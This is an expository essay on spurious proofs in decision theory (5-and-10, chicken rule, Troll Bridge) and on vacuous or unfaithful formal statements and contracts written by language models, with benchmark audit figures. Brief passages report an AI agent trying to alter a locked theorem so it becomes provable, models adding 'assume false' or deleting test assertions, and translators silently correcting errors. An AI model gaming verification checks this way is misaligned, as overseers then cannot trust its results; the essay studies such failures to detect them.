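The same reasoning can't lead the agent to take 10 through a proof of "taking 5 yields 0, and taking 10 yields 10". Such a proof doesn't trigger any action, because the agent takes 10 only by default. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the failure isn't interesting if the agent is hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement. That objection is fair for versions that search only for S, but the program above considers every combination of payoffs. It does treat the two actions differently, as Demski and Garrabrant admit.

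### What the argument needs from the search

Step 2 depends on the length of the proof. "S has a proof" sets no limit on length, whereas the agent eventually stops searching, and if it stops before finding the proof, it takes 10. The usual form of Löb's theorem ignores such limits, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with bounded resources, so a limit alone does not protect the agent. The order of the search doesn't matter for this agent, because any proof with x greater than y leads to the same action.

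Search order does matter for an agent with no default, which accepts the first payoff it can prove for each action and then picks the best. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, goes through the argument line by line and marks two steps that require the agent to know its own search order. The agent must know that it will find the proof of "take 5 → 5". It must also know that, if it provably takes 5, it will find "take 10 → 0" before any other payoff for 10. These steps can't always be available, because otherwise the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes 10.

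Benson-Tilsen then works out what such agents do when they have an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement is provable. For each action, the agent tests possible payoffs from a fixed list. If it provably won't take an action, every payoff for that action is provable, so it records the first one on the list. In the problem with the two bills, if ties go to 10, the agent takes 5 exactly when the first payoff listed for 10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff listed for 5.

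| First payoff tested for 5 | First payoff tested for 10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Looking for short proofs first works here because the true payoffs have very short proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows how this precaution can fail. Suppose the world runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. A non-spurious proof about that payoff has to work through the computation, but the spurious proof can skip it because the agent never reaches that part of the program. If the long computation ends by paying 0 instead, the agent may choose correctly because of a spurious proof, and an engineer who tests it on that case will see nothing wrong.

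Checking proofs carefully doesn't help either. In the same post, a separate program gives the agent a proof that one action yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. The agent verifies the proof and takes that action, although another would have yielded 10. The proof is valid, and Löb's theorem guarantees that the program can find it.

### Agents that don't compare

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, attributes the fault to comparing actions. Suppose an agent instead acts as soon as it proves "take a → payoff at least 7" for some action a. It relies only on a conditional about the action it takes, so the antecedent is true. If it proved this conditional for taking the five-dollar bill, it would take the bill and receive 5, which would make the conditional false. A sound system proves only truths, so it can't prove the conditional for that action.

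However, someone has to choose the threshold, and with a threshold of 4 the agent may take either bill. A more ambitious design keeps a fallback action and abandons it only for an action it can prove is better. Fallenstein shows that this design has the same problem. Suppose a care robot's fallback is to answer calls. It might prove that vacuuming yields 5 and answering yields 1, and then vacuum. Because it never answers, the claim that answering yields 1 is vacuously true.

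### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known repair is to have the agent do whatever it proves it won't do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives a version developed with Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations.) The agent consults an oracle and follows three steps:

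1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose "take 10 → 0" were provable. The system can also prove "take 10 → 10" from the world's program alone. One action can't have two payoffs, so the system would prove that the agent doesn't take 10. Step 1 would then make the agent take 10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't prove anything false, so the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes 10.

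Soares and Fallenstein get a similar effect without an explicit first step. Their agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the current one. A vacuous conditional can then make an action look like the best possible, but never the worst. If the agent relied on one, it would take an action that it provably doesn't take. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the agents in the table above, only this kind of search order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs turn out to be. Each list has to start with a payoff that no possible outcome exceeds.

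Soares and Fallenstein go slightly too far in concluding that the system can never prove that their agent avoids an action. If the search tries "take 10 → 10" first, it succeeds at once, so the system can prove that the agent doesn't take 5. It can then prove "take 5 → x" for every payoff x. The agent still gets its ten dollars, but these conditionals don't show what taking 5 would have brought. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes this kind of gap in "modal" versions of the agent and attributes it to the missing chicken step. Modal versions use provability logic, which has an operator for "is provable". They need no oracle, because an ordinary program can decide every formula of that logic.

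The protection also works only when the agent evaluates itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine applying the same procedure to a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The program provably never outputs Medium, so "Medium → 3" is provable, and the procedure may report Medium as the best option.

An agent without an oracle can instead control how it searches for proofs. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the agent first finds a payoff proof for every action. It then searches for proofs that it won't take some action, up to a length far greater than the length L of the longest payoff proof, such as 10^L. A genuine and a spurious payoff proof about the same action combine into a proof that the agent won't take it, so the second search has a good chance of exposing the spurious proof unless the genuine one is enormously longer.

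*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* objects that spurious conditionals can arise through things that merely accompany the choice. Suppose the agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. A proof might establish that it pictures 5. Choosing 10 would mean picturing 10 as well, a contradiction from which anything follows. I don't think this defeats the oracle version, because the same facts prove that the agent doesn't choose 10, and the oracle would report that. The objection has more force against an agent with a limited search, which might miss that last step.

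Benson-Tilsen has other doubts about the rule. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its program. The rule also carries over poorly to agents that use probabilities, because calculating the expected payoff of an action they are certain not to take requires dividing zero by zero.

Adding some uncertainty makes the division possible but doesn't make the answer sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be malfunctioning if it did, so it keeps going left. Forcing the agent to try random actions gives it real evidence, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably. For example, if an employer can read a security guard's intentions, the guard might go unpunished for stealing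 on a random impulse but would be fired for having a policy of stealing.

### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, is a problem for agents that pass the five-and-ten test. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. The agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff, and we can assume it chooses the stream if there is a tie.

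Suppose that "cross → −10" is provable. If the agent crosses anyway, it must have proved that crossing yields 10, since no lower payoff for crossing is better than wading through the stream. Two different payoffs for crossing are then provable, so the system proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the system can also retrace the agent's search and prove that it does. The system is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if "cross → −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and the agent wades.

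The chicken rule can't prevent this because the agent can't prove that the antecedent "the agent crosses" is false, even though it is. To prove that it won't cross, the agent would have to prove within arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem if arithmetic is consistent.

Demski accepts that an agent that acts only on proofs has some excuse for avoiding the bridge, and objects mainly to its certainty that the bridge would explode. In the version with probabilities, which is more damaging, the agent crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent still refuses to cross, even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would raise it by 10. A learning agent might cross safely for a long time, then find the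 proof and stop.

One commenter defends the reasoning by arguing that an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it had better not cross. Demski replies that a chess player considering a strange move should work out where it leads, rather than reject it because only a mad player would make it and a mad player would go on to lose. I find this persuasive, though Demski concedes that such cases are rare and that Troll Bridge may be too hard. Dropping the chicken rule would remove this difficulty but bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common.

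### What would have happened otherwise

In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat calls the faulty reasoning "causally backwards". It starts from the action and infers that a successful proof search must have led to it. Counterfactual reasoning, which works out what would have happened if things had gone differently, is supposed to go from causes to effects. The standard method for causal diagrams cuts the links between an action and its causes, sets the action by hand and traces only the effects.

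That method doesn't change the agent's copies, so it recommends defecting in the game with two identical programs. Soares and Fallenstein want a *logical* counterfactual, in which the agent's program gives a different output and every copy changes with it. They know of no satisfactory definition. Ranking only the worlds where the condition holds helped with conditional preferences, but it doesn't solve this problem, because there is no consistent world where the program's output differs from its actual output.

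In Benson-Tilsen's simple worlds, the agent can easily avoid the problem by asking what payoff a different program that does take 10 would get. The antecedent is then true, and the payoff is correct. But somebody must first mark every place in the world where the agent's program appears, and the agent was using proofs to find those places. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* similarly notes that keeping the agent's source code out of its axioms works by restoring a separation between the agent and everything else. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also favors setting aside information about the agent, which avoids having to assume a contradiction.

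Another proposal was to trust short proofs, on the theory that genuine consequences are easier to prove than spurious ones. Eisenstat's counterexample has an action that yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and an agent that takes it only after finding a proof of length at most n that it yields 10. The length of a proof that the action *doesn't* yield 10 grows only with the logarithm of n, while any proof that it does must be longer than n. The shorter proof therefore supports the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* offered an improved version of the idea, which Eisenstat also refuted. *Counterfactual Induction* later presented a system based on proof length that gives definite answers about impossible worlds, though those answers may still be wrong.

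Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two that avoid the problem. Using such a logic could block spurious proofs that rely on Löb's theorem, but it wouldn't fix the conditional. An agent that learned some other way that it was going to take 5 could still truthfully conclude that if it takes 10, it gets nothing.

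## Theorem statements written by language models

The agent that took the five-dollar bill relied on a valid proof, so a proof checker would not have stopped it. People who ask AI systems to prove theorems can run into similar trouble. If the formal statement they give the system is badly written, the system can prove it without proving anything they wanted to know.

Much of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant in which people and programs write mathematical statements and proofs as code. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks that each proof establishes its formal statement, but it doesn't check that the statement is faithful, meaning that it matches its informal source. Language models now do much of the translation from ordinary language, called autoformalization, and a translation that compiles may still be wrong. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 227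 graduate-level statements in which a GPT-5.2 agent produced code that compiled for 87% but was faithful for only 58%.

### A period of length zero

CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, once contained a faulty version of an Olympiad problem. The problem concerns an infinite word W made of the letters a and b, which repeats with minimal period N. In other words, shifting W by N places leaves it unchanged, and no smaller shift does. The problem also says that N is greater than 2ⁿ for a positive whole number n, and asks for a proof that at least n finite words have a certain property in W. The formal version expressed minimality with two hypotheses:

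- W has period N
- for every N′ < N, W does not have period N′

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain that the second line should have excluded N′ = 0. Shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged, so every word has period 0. A prover can exploit this as follows:

1. N is greater than 2ⁿ, so 0 < N.
2. By the second hypothesis, with N′ = 0, W does not have period 0.
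3. But W does have period 0.
4. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and any conclusion follows.

No choice of W, N and n makes all the hypotheses true, so the theorem is vacuously true and the kernel correctly accepts this proof. The same four steps would prove that W contains no such words. Requiring 0 < N′ < N in the second hypothesis fixes the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected the problem.

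An engineer could make the same mistake with the care robot. Suppose a theorem is meant to show that the robot answers the first call of the night within ten minutes. The engineer describes the time t of the first call with two hypotheses, "there is a call at t" and "there is no call at any moment s ≤ t". These contradict each other when s = t, so a prover can establish the theorem for any robot, including one that is switched off. The second hypothesis should have used s < t.

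Hypotheses that look sensible on their own can also contradict each other. In another of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' examples, the source lists numbers in increasing order and adds that the number after the last is the first again, a common shorthand for going round in a circle. The Lean version put that extra number in the same list, then required the whole list to increase strictly and its last entry to equal its first.

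### What the audit counted

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, covering 10,318 problems in total. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which included a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable, was vacuous, or had a similarly basic flaw.

Neither number measures the rate of vacuous theorems. Seven of the 13 versions belong to a single benchmark, miniF2F, and two of those seven contain the same formal statements, so their 74 findings are counted twice. Most findings are warnings about arithmetic. Lean defines 2/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0. The checkers reported 1,518 divisions where they couldn't rule out a zero divisor and 796 subtractions where they couldn't rule out a result that would go below zero. Many of these may be harmless.

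The certified findings are also of several kinds. In ProverBench, the checkers found 199 axioms, which Lean accepts without proof and a prover could cite. Another 79 findings across the benchmarks are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. The remaining findings, roughly 120, are contradictory hypotheses and smaller categories.

A false statement can't be proved, but it can be mistaken for a hard problem because nobody expects a prover to solve everything in a benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried two provers on 20 statements with proven faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise a prover's score instead, so the total on a benchmark with both faults can look plausible for the wrong reasons.

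The researchers also had language models look for faults of meaning in 92 problems with known labels. One category covered quantifiers and indexing. A typical indexing error is to number a list from 0 when the source numbers it from 1. Consider the inequality

(Σ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j·aⱼ²)(Σ bⱼ²/j)

where j runs from 1 to n. If j starts at 0 in the Lean version, the first term of each sum on the right is 0, because Lean defines b²/0 as 0. For a list with one entry and a = b = 1, the statement becomes 1 ≤ 0.

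Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.39 on this category and GPT-5.2 had 0.33, even with extended reasoning. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of faults found) on a scale from 0 to 1. Over all categories, the models found about nine in ten faults, but at least 70% of their flags were false alarms. Both models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

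Sometimes people discover that a formal statement is too weak only after a prover proves it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount a case from a December 2025 blog post by Alexeev. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 on the list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, but nobody had noticed that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős intended until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The same project uncovered a wrong variable in the formal statement of problem 480, which required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. A surprisingly easy proof is a useful warning that the statement may be wrong, though easy proofs become less surprising as provers improve.

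### Changing the statement and trying again

Four mechanical tests look for such faults without using the informal source. The faulty theorem about the first call will serve as the example.

**One test replaces the conclusion with "false".** The theorem becomes "if there is a call at t, and no call at any moment s ≤ t, then false." If a prover can prove this, the hypotheses contradict each other. DeepSeek-Prover, a 2024 theorem-proving system, used this test under the name "hypothesis rejection" to remove machine-translated statements with contradictory hypotheses from its training data.

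*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) takes a finished proof, replaces the theorem's conclusion with VacQ, a symbol that has no known properties, and checks whether the proof still compiles. A proof about the robot's arrival should break, since nothing connects VacQ to robots. If it still compiles, it never used the original conclusion, and the likely cause is a contradiction in the hypotheses. This test doesn't require a search for a new proof, but it can miss a contradiction. For example, a proof might split the conclusion "A and B" into two parts and then derive each part from the contradiction. That proof fails for VacQ because VacQ has no parts to split.

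Removing a hypothesis shows whether the theorem needs it. If the theorem still holds, the hypothesis was unnecessary. For example, n − m + m = n holds for natural numbers with m ≤ n. Without that condition, it fails for n = 0 and m = 1, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 0 − 1 + 1 = 1.

This test can also expose a weak conclusion. A textbook exercise in algebra says that every group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version omits the condition, after "there exists", that p is a prime dividing 312. The statement then holds for every finite group with p = 1, so the hypothesis that the group has 312 elements is unnecessary.

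A program can search for a counterexample, meaning values that make every hypothesis true and the conclusion false. If it finds one, the theorem is false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker tries small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10. This search can't reveal that a theorem is vacuous, because no values make all of a vacuous theorem's hypotheses true.

Replacing a theorem's conclusion with "false", or dropping a hypothesis by replacing it with "true", produces a stronger statement. Vacuity detection in model checking uses the same kind of altered statements, called mutants, and the model checker can usually decide whether each one holds. No program can decide this for every mathematical statement, so a failed search for a proof or a counterexample leaves the question open.

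### A strict filter

Mei and Douglas combined these ideas with other checks to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST. A statement must pass three stages:

- One language model compares the Lean statement with the source. Another translates the Lean back into English without seeing any comments, and a judge compares that English with the source.
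- Where possible, a program evaluates the formula numerically at sample points.
- A vacuity check applies the VacQ test to finished proofs and also looks for goals that Lean's simplest proof methods can close at once.

They tested the combination on three sets of labelled statements. The first, called FLMF, comes from their own project.

| Statements | Wrong among accepted: all checks | Wrong among accepted: GPT-5.5 alone | Correct but flagged: all checks | Correct but flagged: GPT-5.5 alone |
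|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLMF | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined checks let through fewer wrong statements but reject many more correct ones. Strictness alone doesn't explain the improvement. LeanScorer, a rival method that has a language model grade each component of a statement, flagged 54.4% of the correct FLMF statements, and 10.8% of the statements it accepted were wrong.

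The 4.8% also depends on the share of statements that are wrong. FLMF contains 289 incorrect statements and only 182 correct ones, partly because Mei and Douglas added deliberate errors. If only 100 statements in 1,000 were wrong and each method made mistakes at the same rates, the combined checks would accept about 2 wrong statements and 494 correct ones, so 0.3% of the accepted statements would be wrong. The single judge would accept about 10 wrong statements and 742 correct ones, or 1.3% wrong. The combined checks would still be safer, but an expert would have to review about 400 correct statements that they flagged.

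The vacuity check contributed little to these totals. The two outside data sets had no finished proofs, so the check could only search for trivial ones. In a wider review that added a collection of research-level statements, it raised 39 flags, of which 21 were false alarms, since some legitimate statements have short proofs.

It caught one error that every other method missed. The library lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z) in the quadrant where the real and imaginary parts of z are both positive, in order of absolute value. The Lean version assumed that a sequence contained all of these zeros in order of increasing real part, which is impossible. By symmetry, swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero. Some zeros lie arbitrarily close to the real axis, so their mirror images have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. This means no zero has the smallest real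 part, so the sequence can't have a first entry.

All the language-model judges accepted this statement, and its proof compiled. The mistake is hard to see because both orderings sound reasonable, and a reader has to know something about the zeros to tell that only one of the orderings exists.

### Why most unfaithful statements pass

Che and colleagues measured how well the mechanical tests work without a language model. Their tool, ProofPatch, replaces the conclusion with "false", drops each hypothesis in turn and searches for counterexamples. They ran it on 1,527 labelled statements, most of which language models had translated from textbook exercises.

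If only contradictory hypotheses and counterexamples count, the tool flagged 47 statements and was right about 45, a precision of 0.96. The other two may be labeling errors, since both statements are false at n = 0. If idle hypotheses also count, the tool flagged 85 statements with a precision of 0.88. Most of the additional false positives were faithful statements with a harmless redundant hypothesis.

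But recall was only 5% by the strict standard and 8% by the broad one. Detectable contradictions were rare in this collection. Of the 47 strict flags, 41 were counterexamples and only six concerned contradictory hypotheses. The researchers had planted three of those six errors.

Most unfaithful statements are consistent and true, but formalize the wrong claim. For example, the task in a 1983 Olympiad problem is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. One version in miniF2F contains only the inequality. Its hypotheses don't conflict and it has no counterexample. No test on the Lean statement alone can reveal that half the problem is missing, because that half appears only in the English. A misplaced quantifier, as in the rules about nurses and patients, often has the same effect.

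A language model can read the English, and the one Che and colleagues tried as a judge found 87% of the unfaithful statements. It was less reliable on the graduate-level statements, where 40 of its 78 flags were correct, compared with 7 of 8 for the mechanical tests. Adding the mechanical evidence to the judge's prompt didn't improve its overall accuracy. Letting strict evidence overrule the judge changed seven verdicts and improved five of them.

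ProofPatch also guards against a prover that changes the statement. Once a human reviewer locks a statement, the tool refuses any edit that alters its meaning. In one experiment, the researchers altered theorems, making most of them false, then locked them and asked an AI agent to prove them. In one run, the agent tried to restore a hypothesis the researchers had removed, which would have made the theorem true again, but the tool refused the edit.

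A theorem's meaning can also change when someone rewrites a definition it uses, even if the theorem's text stays the same. ProofPatch therefore tracks definitions as well. When Che and colleagues replayed 229 real revisions to Mathlib, Lean's main library, ProofPatch sent 118 theorems back for review, including 78 whose text hadn't changed.

### Comparing with a trusted version

If an expert has already written a correct formal statement, a program can check a new translation against it by trying to prove that each implies the other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test accepts far too many wrong translations, because any two theorems imply each other. For example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are both theorems, so a prover can establish each implication by proving its "then" part and ignoring its "if" part. A vacuous translation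 is also a theorem, so it counts as equivalent to every correct theorem. A stronger prover will find more such pairs.

SemantEq therefore restricts the steps a proof may use to turn one statement into the other. A proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite with an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement in simple ways, such as dropping one part of an "and". There must be a chain of these steps in each direction. A separate "explosion check" rejects a proof that reaches its goal by deriving "false" from its assumptions.

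The researchers assembled 100 pairs of statements that are not equivalent, including four pairs with contradictory hypotheses. An earlier method, BEq+, accepted 54 of the pairs, including those four. SemantEq accepted none, but it accepted three when its explosion check was switched off.

On 1,303 pairs from a standard benchmark, SemantEq accepted no non-equivalent pairs and 65.6% of the equivalent ones, compared with 61.8% for BEq+. The researchers had revised some of the labels used for these figures, and they reviewed most of the revised pairs because their own tools had failed to accept them. With the original labels, SemantEq still leads by 51.4% to 48.8%, but both methods miss about half of the equivalent pairs.

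Restricting proofs matters more when a language model writes them. When asked only for a proof that compiles, the model proved both directions for about two in five of 104 non-equivalent pairs. SemantEq's audit rejected all of these proofs and accepted up to 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the search without a language model.

The method can't be used without a trusted version, and someone formalising a new rule for a care robot usually has only the English version. It also accepts a translation that repeats a mistake in the trusted version.

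### Translating mistakes faithfully

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, test translators without a trusted formal version. They want to know whether Lean can check a language model's mathematical reasoning one step at a time, which requires a translator that preserves mistakes. The test works as follows:

1. Take a correct step of reasoning in English.
2. Have a language model change it slightly so that it becomes wrong.
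3. Give both versions to the translator.
4. Have a prover try to prove or refute each translation.

A faithful translator turns a correct step into a true statement and a wrong step into a false one. If the translation of a wrong step is provable, the translator has made what Cornish and colleagues call a "silent correction".

One silent correction made a false statement vacuous. The step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version changed the number 45 to 51. A translator called Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number when it translated the original, but declared x to be a natural number when it translated the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became vacuously true.

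Cornish and colleagues tested eight translators on 12,784 steps and their altered versions. The four small models trained for translation all made many silent corrections. Of these, Goedel was the best at preserving correct steps, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems, likely because its training favoured statements that a prover could prove. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made considerably fewer.

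The test gives only a lower bound on unfaithfulness. A translator that turned every correct step into "0 = 0" and every wrong step into "0 = 1" would pass every time, although its output would preserve nothing from the source except whether each step was correct.

Such empty translations appeared in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which used Lean to choose among a language model's sampled answers to competition problems. With a small translator, the system proved some answer for 28% of the problems, but a manual audit found that only about 43% of those proofs were faithful to the original problem. The rest proved something true but irrelevant, or an identity of the form X = X.

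A proof was better evidence for an answer when more of the sampled answers had proofs. The most common proved answer was correct 96% of the time when most of the sampled answers had proofs, but only 20% of the time when few did. Mei and Douglas's search for trivial proofs would catch a statement like X = X, but it could miss a true statement about something other than the question, because such a statement can have a long, valid proof.

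## Formulas, program contracts and completion checks written by language models

Language models also write specifications for robots, programs and chips. A faulty specification can let a broken program or an unsafe robot pass its checks, whereas a faulty theorem statement leads to a useless proof. The same problem arises with AI agents, because somebody has to specify when an agent's task counts as finished.

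### Two readings of "every rover"

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested translation from English into ATL, a logic that adds statements about what agents can bring about. For example, ⟨⟨R1⟩⟩G safe means that rover R1 has a strategy that keeps "safe" true forever, whatever the other agents do. Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences with matching formulas and made many of the sentences deliberately ambiguous. One of them is "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." With three rovers, it has two readings:

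- separately: ⟨⟨R1⟩⟩G ¬hazard1 ∧ ⟨⟨R2⟩⟩G ¬hazard2 ∧ ⟨⟨R3⟩⟩G ¬hazard3
- jointly: ⟨⟨R1, R2, R3⟩⟩G ¬hazard

Here "hazard1" means that R1 is in a hazardous area. If "hazard" means that at least one rover is in such an area, the joint reading is weaker than the individual one. When each rover has a strategy that keeps it safe whatever the others do, all three can follow their strategies at once, so the joint reading also holds. But the joint reading can hold when the individual one doesn't, for instance on a narrow ledge where two rovers stay safe only if they make way for each other. The joint formula would therefore be too weak for an engineer who needs each rover to be safe even when the others malfunction.

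Both formulas require only that a safe strategy exists. At the start of a run, they are true of rovers that could stay out of the hazardous area but are about to drive into it. An engineer who wants the rovers to stay out has to require G ¬hazard itself.

A translation of this sentence counted as correct only if it gave both readings. Aruta and colleagues first checked whether a translation exactly matched the expert's formula. If it didn't, a language model judged whether the two had the same meaning. On 218 test sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 69% without examples in its prompt, but only 21% of its answers matched exactly. With examples, it scored 86%. A much smaller open model, fine-tuned on the experts' formulas, scored 84%.

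The scores for meaning depend heavily on the judge. These scores come from Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed with human experts more often than five other models did. When GPT-5.4 judged its own answers, its score fell from 86% to 63%. It was too strict about harmless name changes, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged".

Neither measure can reveal a fault in the expert's formula. Another sentence says that a drone can guarantee its eventual return to base, "and the rover can too". The reference translation is

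⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩F at_base ∧ ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩F at_base

This uses one fact, "at_base", for both machines, so it doesn't specify which of them is at the base. If "at_base" is true whenever either machine is at the base, a drone that never leaves makes the part about the rover true, even if the rover can't move.

### Contracts that any program meets

A program contract consists of a precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. A program meets the contract if the postcondition holds after every run that began with the precondition true. This is another implication, so every program meets the contract if no input satisfies the precondition or if every output satisfies the postcondition.

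A contract can also be partly empty. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, had language models write contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One routine searches an array for a value x and returns a position where x occurs, or −1 if x is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote two promises:

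- if the result is −1, x is not in the array
- if the result is 0 or more, it is a position in the array and x is there

A routine that always returns −2 satisfies both guarantees, because the condition in each one is never true. Adding the requirement "the result is at least −1" rules out this routine.

The routine's code was correct, so the verifier accepted it under the weak contract. The test cases exposed the problem because Dafny's verifier checks a test using only the routine's contract, without running the code. One test requires a search for 2 in the array [3, 2, 1, 3] to return position 1. The verifier couldn't prove this because the contract also allowed −2. If the code had been run, it would have returned 1 and the test would have passed without exposing the problem.

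A contract that guarantees too much needs a different kind of test. In another attempt, the model wrote a contract that guaranteed the *first* position of x, although the English description allowed any position. Faria and colleagues therefore added tests that should fail, such as one asserting that a search for 3 in the same array returns position 0. The verifier can't prove this under the intended contract, because 3 also occurs at the end of the array. If the verifier does prove it, the contract is too strong. Similarly, a forbidden call, such as a binary search on an unsorted array, tests whether the precondition is too weak.

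The table shows what each kind of test does with each fault, and bold marks the result that exposes it.

| Fault in the contract | Ordinary test | Test that ought to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition impossible | **fails**, since no call is allowed | fails |
| Precondition too weak | passes | **passes** |
| Postcondition too weak | **fails** | fails |
| Postcondition too strong | passes | **passes** |

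Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced contracts and proofs that verified for 108 of 110 programs, which averaged about 23 lines each. Faria and colleagues compared all 110 contracts with expert versions and found 106 equivalent. Three of the other four had preconditions that were too weak, and one had a postcondition that was too strong. After the researchers added tests that should fail, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four.

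A verifier can also check directly for contradictory assumptions. To prove a claim, it typically gives a solver the assumptions and the claim's negation, and has the solver search for a contradiction. If the solver finds one without using the negation, the assumptions contradict each other. Dafny has an option that warns about such proofs. This option can flag code that verifies only because its precondition is impossible to satisfy, but it doesn't flag the routine that returns −2, because that routine's assumptions are consistent.

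Language models can introduce contradictions while repairing a failed proof. Dafny lets a programmer write an "assume" statement, which the verifier accepts without proof. Assuming "false" makes everything after it provable. Faria and colleagues instructed the models not to add such statements or remove test assertions, but they still recommend that a person inspect the result.

### One "for all" too many

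Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six language models write contracts for 164 short programming problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. One problem is to return the first of the longest strings in a list. For a non-empty list, Claude 4.5 Opus required that the result s be in the list, that it have the maximum length, and that

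for all positions i and j, if s is at i and a longest string is at j, then i ≤ j

This works for the list ["aa", "bb"]. The result "aa" passes because it is at position 0, before every other position. The result "bb" fails because it is at position 1 and there is a longest string at position 0.

For the input ["a", "a"], the result has to be "a", which is at both positions. With i = 1 and j = 0, the contract requires 1 ≤ 0, so no output satisfies it. The same happens whenever the first longest string appears again later in the list.

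The contract should have required that *there is* a position i where s occurs and i ≤ j for every position j of a longest string. Changing "for all i" to "there is an i" but keeping "if s is at i" would introduce the mistake described earlier of combining "there exists" with →. We could choose i = 100, where the list has no string, so "s is at i" would be false and the implication would be true. The contract would then accept "bb" for the list ["aa", "bb"].

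People usually notice an unsatisfiable postcondition because correct programs fail verification. But a verifier that doesn't check whether programs finish would accept a program that runs forever on lists with repeats, since it never returns a wrong output. If other code relies on the contract and nobody has verified the program, the verifier can prove anything about what happens after a call with such a list.

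Yang and colleagues tested each contract on an average of about 756 correct outputs per problem and 10 wrong ones, which they generated by planting bugs in a correct program, such as swapping + and −. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove in Rocq that the contract accepted each output. A contract passed if Gemini found a proof for every correct output and for none of the wrong ones.

Gemini's own contracts did best, with 46 of 164 passing, and DeepSeek-V3.1's did worst, with 2. The score depends on the strength of the prover as well as the quality of the contract, so the contracts that failed weren't necessarily wrong. When experts wrote and reviewed contracts for the same problems, Gemini could prove for only 50 of them that they accepted every correct output.

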